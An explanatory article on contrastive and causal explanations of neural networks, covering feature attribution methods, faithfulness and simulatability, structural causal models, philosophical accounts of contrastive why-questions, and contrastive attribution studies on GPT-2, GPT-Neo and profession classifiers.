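# Contrastive and Causal Explanations of Neural Models

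## What does it mean to explain a neural network's decision?

Contrastive and causal explanations are two ways of accounting for what a neural network does. A contrastive explanation gives the reason a network produced one output (the fact) rather than another (the foil), such as why it rated a restaurant review negative rather than neutral. A causal explanation describes what would happen to the output if a word in the review, a property such as the quality of the service, or a number inside the network changed. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field of making AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Much of that field relies on a simpler method, feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Contrastive explanation is unrelated to contrastive learning, a way of training networks by comparing similar and dissimilar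 examples.

### From input to probabilities

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Suppose that one has to sort restaurant reviews into negative, neutral and positive. The network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer yields one raw score for each possible output, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

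$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for negative, neutral and positive give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, with $z_i - z_j = \ln(p_i/p_j)$. As *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out, an input that adds the same amount to every logit therefore has no effect on the probabilities.

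Explaining the output requires choosing which of these numbers to explain, and the choice affects how much credit each input gets. Shrikumar and colleagues imagine two inputs whose sum is the logit of a yes-or-no classifier. If either input is set to 100 while the other stays at 0, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to practically 1, so that input gets a credit of 0.5. If both are set to 100, they share the same rise and each gets only 0.25, although each adds as much to the logit as before. Measured on the logit, an input set to 100 gets a credit of 100 in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining logits. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a logit is further removed from the model's final decision than a probability is, so a score in logits is harder to translate into "how much did this matter?".

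### Why the weights are not an explanation

In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the weights explain a good deal. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the influence of feature $i$ on every prediction, and $\beta_i x_i$ is its contribution to a particular prediction, relative to $x_i = 0$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, start from this case and note that this kind of explanation does not extend to deep networks, which perform too many operations for anyone to find a feature's role by inspecting parameters.

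Neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size, but also because an input's effect can depend on the other inputs. In a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 when $x_2$ is 1 but has no effect when $x_2$ is 0, even though the weight on $x_1$ is 1 in both cases. A real network stacks many such units. The numbers inside it also have no labels to show what they represent. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) ask what a given dimension of a word vector, or a given unit in a middle layer, stands for, and call it a mystery at every level.

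Different weights can also implement the same function. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that training may arrive at either version, depending on where it started, and argue that an explanation should be the same for both.

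Linear weights can also be misleading. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of a flu-risk model whose weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution keeps the network's weights fixed and scores each input feature by how the output depends on it. Below, $f$ is the number to explain, such as a logit, and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$.

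The cheapest method is gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient is the slope of the output for small changes in the feature, like the coefficient in a linear model. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero.

Erasure replaces the estimate with a trial. Remove the feature, run the network again and take the difference:

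$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Li and colleagues apply this to words, single dimensions of word vectors, and units inside the network. They divide the change in score by the original score and average the result over many examples.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with a weakness of the plain gradient, which is zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if the feature did a great deal to bring it there. Their method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a row of zeros in place of the word vectors. It collects the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

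$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they share out the whole difference between the input and the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory. Chen and colleagues introduce them with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work: an employee's fair share is the extra profit that he or she brings, averaged over all the groups of colleagues who might be there. With features for employees, $D$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present,

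$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

A network cannot run with features missing, so their values must be filled in. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Lundberg and Lee often approximate this by drawing the missing values from background data and averaging the model's outputs. The feature scores then add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

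*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's outputs on altered copies of a single input. LIME then uses the simple model's coefficients as scores.

The four formulas can disagree even on a simple function. One example is $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, and the other two rows follow from the formulas above.

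| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure (set to zero) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No row contains a mistake. Only $x_1$ currently limits the output, so the gradients give it all the credit. Removing either number takes the output to zero, so erasure credits both in full, and its scores sum to twice the output. Shapley values split the credit because both numbers are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring the gradient result or the Shapley result is somewhat subjective.

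An attribution depends on the baseline as much as on the formula. Chen and colleagues describe two equivalent linear models that use height, weight and gender, but one codes men as 0 and the other codes them as 1. With a baseline of zeros, gender gets a score of 0 in the first model and −10 in the second for the same man. Every attribution thus involves a comparison with another input, whereas the foil of a contrastive explanation is another output.

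### What an explanation covers, and how good it is

A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give "Why was this example classified as a car?" as a typical local question. Scoring how much each word in one review matters gives a local explanation, and listing the words that matter most across ten thousand reviews gives a global one.

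Researchers also distinguish post hoc explanations, which are produced for a finished model, from explanations by design, which come from the model's own structure. Running LIME on the review network is post hoc. A shallow decision tree is explainable by design, since a person can follow the path from the first question to the answer. Deeper trees are harder to follow, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard decision trees. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree, or a long enough list of rules, is less transparent than a compact neural network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "interpretable by design" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Its example is attention, the weights with which many networks mix information from different words. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation,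 but others later questioned this.

Such a test should look for faithfulness, which is how well the explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with the reasons people would give, and so how convincing they find it. Suppose the review network calls a review negative merely because it is long. An explanation that highlights "slow service" is plausible but unfaithful. One that points to the length is faithful, though most readers would find it odd. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce a sentence of justification. This training rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case of all for a judge who sees it alongside a predicted risk of reoffending and takes it for the model's real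 grounds.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies and so loses something, which is why a method's faithfulness should be judged by degree, for particular models and inputs, rather than as a yes or no. How to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can only assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

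Simulatability is a more practical standard: how well a person who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two tests of it. In forward simulation a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation the person sees a review, the network's rating and an explanation, and then predicts the rating of an edited review, say one with "slow" changed to "quick". (Lipton uses the same word for something stricter, a model small enough for a person to work through every step of the calculation, and that sense is still in use.)

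According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), this standard shifts attention from faithfulness to usefulness. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, "negative, because the customer was unhappy" reveals the model's output but nothing about how the model computed it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would be a false account of its decision.

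### Seeing, doing and imagining

The word "causal" has a precise meaning here, and it comes from the study of structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from its direct causes, together with a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the idea with hospital patients, whose health before treatment affects both the treatment that the doctor chooses and the outcome. With invented numbers, the model might be:

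$$H := U_H, \qquad T := 1 - H, \qquad Y := 4H + T + U_Y$$

$H$ is health before treatment, good (1) for half of the patients and poor (0) for the others. $T$ is the treatment, intensive (1) or standard (0), and the doctor gives the intensive one to patients in poor health. $Y$ is a recovery score, where higher is better. $U_Y$ is everything else that affects recovery, and it averages zero in both groups.

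Patients on intensive treatment score 1 on average and the others score 4, so intensive treatment is associated with worse recovery. Anyone can see this association in the hospital's records. It reflects the doctor's policy of giving sicker patients the intensive treatment.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and lets everything that depends on it change accordingly. In the model, this means replacing the equation for $T$ with $T := 1$. Average recovery across all patients is then 3, compared with 2 under $T := 0$, so the treatment helps by one point on average. The effect of setting the treatment is usually written $p(y \mid \text{do}(t))$, while $p(y \mid t)$ describes outcomes among patients who happened to get it. Kaddour and colleagues also give the example of an espresso machine, where the gauge is a good guide to the boiler pressure but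 forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case whose outcome is already known. Suppose a patient in poor health had the intensive treatment and scored 3. We can calculate her score under the standard treatment in three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer her noise term from the record: $U_Y = 3 - 0 - 1 = 2$. The second, action, is to replace the treatment equation with $T := 0$. The third, prediction, is to run the equations again with the same noise term, which gives $0 + 0 + 2 = 2$. Patients in poor health would average 0 on the standard treatment, but she would have scored 2 because the calculation holds fixed the factors outside the model that added two points to her actual score.

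Answering each question requires more knowledge than answering the one before it. Data that show which variables are associated generally don't determine the effect of an intervention, and even a perfect experiment on a population may not determine the counterfactual for one person.

For a neural network, these questions can be about the network itself or about the world its inputs describe. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's file lowers the predicted risk. That is a true causal statement about the model, but treating it as a statement about patients could kill someone. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for Shapley values that fill in missing features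 from background data, where the interventions change the model's inputs but not the things those inputs represent.

Experiments are unusually easy to run inside a trained network because it is a set of equations in which earlier values determine later ones. If the network runs without randomness, there is also no hidden noise to infer. An experimenter can set any number in it, recompute the rest and see the exact result, for the same input, as often as necessary. A concept such as service quality is harder to manipulate because no single number in the network represents it.

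## What makes an explanation contrastive?

Suppose a program labels a photograph "crow" and someone asks why. The beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour all contributed to the label, so listing them is a true answer. Tim Miller (2018) points out in *Contrastive Explanation* that the same list is a poor answer for someone who wants to know why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie". Magpies also have beaks, feathers, wings and feet, so most of the list is irrelevant to that question. A more helpful answer gives a feature on which the two birds differ, such as the white in a magpie's plumage.

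### Why-questions and their alternatives

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) divides a why-question into three parts: a topic $P_k$, a contrast class $X$ of propositions that includes the topic, and a relevance relation $R$. An answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". For the answer to be correct, $P_k$ and $A$ must be true, the other members of $X$ must be false, and $A$ must stand in the relation $R$ to the topic and its contrast class. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can therefore be several different questions, depending on whether the alternatives are other people who could have eaten it, other fruit he could have eaten, or other things he could have done with the apple.

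The relation $R$ determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. In van Fraassen's story, a tower casts a long shadow over a terrace. A physicist would explain the shadow by the tower's height, but in the story the shadow also explains the height, because the builder made the tower that high so that its shadow would reach the terrace. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that the theory doesn't adequately limit $R$, so almost anything could count as relevant.

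The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) proposed such a limit for causal explanations in 1990. His difference condition requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. A standard example concerns paresis, a late complication of syphilis that only a minority of untreated patients develop. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, even though paresis was unlikely for Smith too. If Jones also had syphilis, it doesn't explain the difference, although it is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

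The condition also fits an example that Peter Lipton uses in *Making a Difference* to show that not every cause explains its effect. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it, because the oxygen would still have been there if there had been no fire.

Peter Lipton's condition depends on the word "corresponding", which David Lewis's similar test lacks. Lewis's test requires an event in the actual causal history that would have been missing from the history of the alternative, had the alternative happened. Lewis explained that he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass his test, because it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. Lipton's condition rules it out because the Oxford invitation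 corresponds to it. But someone has to decide which events correspond.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and argues that, even if they are, traditional theories can account for them. For instance, one could answer "Why P rather than Q?" by explaining why P happened and why Q did not. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replies that these two explanations may have nothing in common, which leaves the questioner to work out the difference alone. This is a good reason to compute contrastive explanations, but it does not refute Ruben, because an explanation can be complete even if it is inconvenient to use.

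### One case or two

Smith and Jones could both have got paresis, whereas the program could not give one photograph both labels. The photograph example involves the question "Why P rather than Q?", which is about a single case in which P happened and Q did not, while the paresis example involves "Why P here but Q there?", which is about two cases, with P happening in one and Q in the other. For the restaurant reviews, the first question might be "Why did the network rate this review negative rather than neutral?" and the second "Why did it rate this review negative but that one neutral?"

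Miller gives each question its own definition, using structural causal models. He starts from the notion of an actual cause that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. Roughly, an actual cause of an event is a smallest set of variable values that held, such that the event would not have happened had those values been different, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values. For a "rather than" question, the core of Miller's definition is a pair $\langle X = x,\; X = y \rangle$, in which the same variables take two sets of values:

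1. $X = x$ is at least part of an actual cause of the fact P.
2. The foil Q is false in the actual situation.
3. Some intervention on the model produces a situation in which $X = y$ is at least part of an actual cause of Q.
4. The values $x$ and $y$ have nothing in common.

The fourth requirement is the difference condition. For example, a classifier might output "crow" for a bird with a beak, all-black plumage and a short tail, "magpie" for one with a beak, black-and-white plumage and a long tail, and "other" for anything else. The beak is a cause of "crow", because without it the output would be "other". The beak would also be a cause of "magpie", with the same value, so it fails the difference condition. Plumage meets the condition, with $x$ = all black and $y$ = black and white.

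A "but" question compares two actual cases, so it needs no imagined situation. P has its cause in one case and Q has its cause in the other, and the explanation pairs the values that differ between the two causes.

Halpern and Pearl's theory of explanation, which Miller extends, also requires an explanation to give the questioner a cause they did not already know.

Mahmood and colleagues make a similar distinction in description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts about individuals and the concepts they fall under, from which a program can derive further facts. A question can contrast two individuals under the same concept, as in "Why was Alice hired and not Bob?", or two concepts for the same individual, as in "Why does Bob count as a theorist and not as an AI expert?"

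In an example from Mahmood and colleagues, a company hires people who are qualified and are AI experts. Anyone who publishes or works in an AI field is an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in pure mathematics. The method finds a minimal set of statements from which "Alice is hired" follows, then a minimal set of additions that would make "Bob is hired" follow, and compares the two derivations. Two statements correspond if swapping the names turns one into the other, so the method matches "Alice is qualified" with "Bob is qualified" and drops both. The remaining difference is that Alice publishes in machine learning and the same statement about Bob is missing.

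Explanations for the two kinds of contrast also differ in how hard they are to compute. In the simple description logic $\mathcal{EL}$, a program can explain a contrast between individuals in polynomial time by substituting Bob's name into a derivation for Alice. For a contrast between concepts, deciding whether an explanation with at most $n$ statements exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

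Mahmood and colleagues tested the method for individuals on 41 existing knowledge bases of up to 10,000 statements each. The explanations were short, averaging 1.35 statements about the fact and one missing statement about the foil, and took about 0.4 seconds to compute. The test did not measure whether people find the explanations helpful. The method also does not carry over directly to a neural network, which has no list of statements to compare.

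### The difference and the change

A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between fact and foil, while a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have produced the foil. Researchers often treat the two as the same. Mittelstadt and colleagues, for example, call methods contrastive if they show a person altered data that would have led to a different result. The two do often coincide. "Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob does not" states the difference, and "if Bob had published in machine learning, he would have been hired" states a change that removes it.

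But other changes would also have got Bob hired. By the company's rules, a job in machine learning would have made him an AI expert. "If you had worked in machine learning, we would have hired you" is true and perhaps useful career advice, but it does not explain what set Alice apart, because her hiring rested on her publications and the knowledge base does not mention any such job for her. Mahmood and colleagues' definition also allows this explanation, so they add a score for how far the reasoning about the foil diverges from the reasoning about the fact, and they prefer explanations with lower scores. The explanation by publications scores 0 and the one by employment scores 4. An even odder change, reclassifying mathematics as an AI field, would get Bob hired without his having done anything differently.

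Conversely, a contrastive explanation can give one difference that mattered without including every change needed to reach the other output, as a counterfactual must. The imaginary bird classifier requires both black-and-white plumage and a long tail for "magpie". "Because the plumage is all black, not black and white" meets Miller's requirements for an answer to "why crow rather than magpie?". Yet changing only the plumage in the photograph would yield "other", and getting "magpie" would require changing the tail too. Miller also has an example in which the explanation cites less than the change that would bring about the foil.

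A method that finds the smallest change to an input that would alter the output does not necessarily find the reason for the original output. An applicant who wants a different decision next time needs to know what to change, while one who suspects unfair treatment compared with another applicant needs to know which difference between them led to the different decisions.

### Finding the unstated foil

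People who ask why something happened rarely say what alternative they have in mind. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main claims is that when people ask why P happened, they mean why P happened instead of some foil Q, even if they don't state Q. The evidence combines philosophical argument with experiments, some of which show that people tend to ask for explanations when something abnormal happens. In a category-learning experiment by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon, people who explained why an item belonged to one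 category implicitly referred to another. Such results make it likely that contrast shapes many explanations. They are weaker evidence that people always explain by contrast, and Eberle and colleagues dispute the claim in a later annotation study.

If surprise prompts the question, the foil should be what the questioner expected. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested this idea against two others with 200 people in the United States. Everyone read the same 15 short scenes, three variations on each of five situations. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room. The first group read "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. The other three groups never saw the why-question. One chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another chose the alternative closest to what she did, and the last chose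 what could have happened instead.

The last group's answers predicted the foil best. Across the 45 alternatives, the share of people who picked an alternative as the foil correlated at 0.82 with the share who thought it could have happened instead, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. Learning the outcome changes which alternatives come to mind. In one version of the scene, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anyone acts, Frank seems likely to do something. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural foil is Sally turning on the air conditioning. The three measures overlap heavily, though, with a correlation of 0.86 between expectations before and after the outcome, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate their effects.

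Besch and Gerstenberg then asked four language models the same questions, with 50 samples per question. The table shows how much of the variation in foil choices was accounted for by the answers to "what could have happened instead?", and in how many scenes a model's most common foil matched people's most common foil.

| | Variation accounted for | Scenes matching people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | – |
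| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 10 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 12 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 5 of 15 |

Random choice among the three alternatives in each scene would match people in about five scenes, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. The two larger models often chose the same foil as people, but their choices fitted their own stated expectations less well. A second analysis tried to predict individual choices. Hindsight and closeness each predicted people's choices better than a uniform guess, but no measure did so for any of the models.

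Five situations with ready-made alternatives are a narrow basis for conclusions about conversation, where people think up their own foils and often signal them by stressing a word ("why did *Sally* open the window?"). The questions were also all about human actions, and people may have different expectations of a classifier. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that users of chatbots may need to state the foil explicitly. This is easy for a network with a fixed set of outputs, since the user can pick the foil from the list.

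## How are inputs scored for "why this output rather than that one"?

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so any of tens of thousands of tokens can serve as the foil. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Ordinary feature attribution usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it rules out "bark" and "barked". But "crying" and "walking" can also follow "from", so its high score does not explain why GPT-2 preferred "barking" to those words.

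### Changing the target

Yin and Neubig apply three existing attribution methods to the difference between the logits of the fact and the foil, $z_P - z_Q$, instead of to the fact's logit $z_P$ alone. In the formulas, $x_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th input token, and $\nabla_{x_i}$ stands for the slopes with respect to each number in that vector.

The contrastive gradient norm adds up the sizes of the slopes and ignores their signs:

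$$\phi_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}(z_P - z_Q) \rVert_1$$

In contrastive gradient times input, the products for all the numbers in a token's vector add up to one score:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}(z_P - z_Q)$$

Contrastive erasure sets the token's vector to zero and measures how far the gap between the two logits shrinks:

$$\phi_i = \bigl[z_P(x) - z_Q(x)\bigr] - \bigl[z_P(x_{\setminus i}) - z_Q(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

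With both gradient times input and erasure, a positive score means the token favours the fact over the foil. Erasure is usually the slowest of the three methods because it needs an extra run of the model for every token.

An invented model shows the effect. It has three inputs, "stop", "dog" and "from", each equal to 1 when the word is present, and three possible outputs. Each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs:

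| Output | Weight of "stop" | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "from" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| crying | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| walking | −1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Because the model is linear and every input is 1, gradient times input and erasure both return the weights. The plain scores for "barking" are (1, 2, 4), so "from" scores highest. With "crying" as the foil, the scores are (0, 2, 0) and only "dog" has a nonzero score, while with "walking" as the foil, they are (2, 0, 0) and only "stop" does. Yin and Neubig report the same pattern for the real sentence, where "dog" made GPT-2 favour "barking" over "crying" and "stop" made it favour "barking" over "walking".

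### Subtracting one attribution from another

The slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes, so contrastive gradient times input splits into two familiar parts:

$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}(z_P - z_Q) = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} z_P \; - \; x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} z_Q$$

A token's contrastive score is its ordinary score for the fact minus its ordinary score for the foil. The same holds for erasure, and for integrated gradients and Shapley values, which only add up slopes or differences in output. Contrastive attribution is therefore feature attribution with a new target, and any problems with the ordinary scores, such as an arbitrary baseline, carry over.

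The subtraction also means that an input can score zero and still have a large effect on each output. In the invented model, "from" scores zero against both foils because it adds 4 to every logit. In a model with more outputs, removing "from" might give "bark" the highest logit.

The contrastive gradient norm can't be split into a norm for the fact minus a norm for the foil, because each norm discards the sign. "Stop" has a weight of 1 for "barking" and −1 for "walking". Both weights have a norm of 1, so subtracting the norms gives "stop" a score of 0 and misses the only word that separates these two outputs. The contrastive gradient norm subtracts the weights first and gives $|1 - (-1)| = 2$. It still doesn't show which output a word favors, so swapping fact and foil leaves every score the same.

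### The contrast in a probability

The plain score for "barking" puts "from" first partly because it explains a logit. Explaining the logarithm of the probability gives a different result. Softmax makes that logarithm $\ln p_P = z_P - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its slope is

$$\nabla_{x_i} \ln p_P = \nabla_{x_i} z_P - \sum_j p_j \nabla_{x_i} z_j = \sum_{j \neq P} p_j \, \nabla_{x_i} (z_P - z_j)$$

The right-hand side is a sum of contrasts with every other output, each weighted by that output's probability. In the invented model, "barking" has a probability of 0.787 and the other two outputs have about 0.107 each. Multiplying (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0) by 0.107 and adding them gives scores of about (0.21, 0.21, 0), so "from" gets a score of zero even though no foil was named.

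Explaining the probability itself multiplies all three scores by 0.787 and leaves their order unchanged. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which re-examines a method for image classifiers, likewise argues that working backwards from the softmax probability, but not from the logit, yields a weighted contrastive explanation. The review also cautions that the original experiments judged explanations by their effect on the target's probability, so a method that attributes that probability was almost bound to do best.

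A weighted mix is less informative than a named foil, though. "Stop" and "dog" both score 0.21, but the scores don't show that "dog" counts against "crying" and "stop" counts against "walking".

### Keeping only what separates two outputs

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the contrast inside the network. Just before its last layer, a classifier has turned the input into a single vector $h$. Each output has its own weight vector $w$, and its logit is $w \cdot h$. The difference between two logits therefore depends on $h$ only through one direction, $u = w_P - w_Q$. Jacovi and colleagues project $h$ onto that direction:

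$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u} \, h$$

The projection keeps only the part of $h$ that lies along $u$. In the invented model, the three inputs can serve as the entries of $h = (1, 1, 1)$. For "barking" and "crying", $u = (0, 2, 0)$ and the projection is $(0, 1, 0)$, which keeps "dog" and drops the other two words. The logits fall from 7 and 5 to 2 and 0, but the gap between them is still 2.

To find out what the gap depends on, Jacovi and colleagues remove something from the input or from $h$ and compare the fact's share of the two probabilities before ($p$) and after ($q$):

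$$\delta = \frac{p_P}{p_P + p_Q} - \frac{q_P}{q_P + q_Q}$$

Removing "dog" makes the logits of "barking" and "crying" equal, so the share falls from 0.88 to 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.38. Each share depends only on the difference between the two logits, which the projection does not change. Masking a word therefore gives the same $\delta$ with or without the projection, and the measure amounts to contrastive erasure on a probability scale.

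Jacovi and colleagues applied the measure to a classifier that sorts short biographies into 27 professions. They erased the information about gender that a linear classifier could read from $h$. Among the contrasts they report, "paralegal" rather than "attorney" changed most, with a $\delta$ of 0.80, followed by "professor" rather than "teacher" at 0.23. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys are men. When they masked names and pronouns instead, the preference for "paralegal" over "attorney" moved by 10.5 percentage points on average, and the preference for "paralegal" over "composer" by 0.02. A plain score for "she" could show that the pronoun counts towards "paralegal", but not that it counts mainly against a similar profession with more men.

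They found a similar selectivity in a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When both sentences share their main words, the model is more likely to predict "follows". Erasing this cue changed the preference for "follows" over "neither" by 0.433, but changed the preference for "follows" over "contradicts" by only 0.006.

For image classifiers, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions that support a class. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo", the adapted method highlights the bird's neck. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the gap between two logits to visual concepts, which are recurring visual properties extracted automatically from the network, rather than to pixels.

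### Tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

Yin and Neubig first tested their scores on sentences where grammar determines which words are the right evidence. They took examples from BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong, so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" high. They tested GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, both very small by current standards.

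On average, the contrastive scores matched the known evidence better than the plain ones, but the detailed results for 11 sentence patterns are more mixed. The table counts the patterns in which the contrastive version did better on one measure, mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the evidence (1 for first place, 1/2 for second).

| Method made contrastive | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
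|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 7 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Gradient times input | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Erasure | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Making the scores contrastive reliably improved erasure, but it made gradient times input worse on most patterns in GPT-Neo. Distance explains some of the variation, since Yin and Neubig found that the advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the evidence against "mice" is "this", the word immediately before. On such sentences in GPT-2, plain gradient times input scored 0.98, while the contrastive version scored 0.51 and random scores got 0.44. A method that tends to favour the last word before the prediction will do well on these sentences even if it doesn't reflect what the model did. The test also assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would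 pick, so it partly measures plausibility.

The second test measured simulatability. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, such as "herself" and "himself", and guessed which one GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 word pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements across all students. GPT-2 had predicted the correct word in half of the sentences, so students could not beat chance by always picking the correct word.

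| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Making the scores contrastive raised students' accuracy by about 1.5 points. After accounting for differences between students and word pairs, Yin and Neubig obtained a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. Students found contrastive erasure useful 64.9% of the time, against 46.5% for plain erasure, but it made their guesses only slightly more accurate. When GPT-2 was wrong, they did little better than chance with any kind of explanation.

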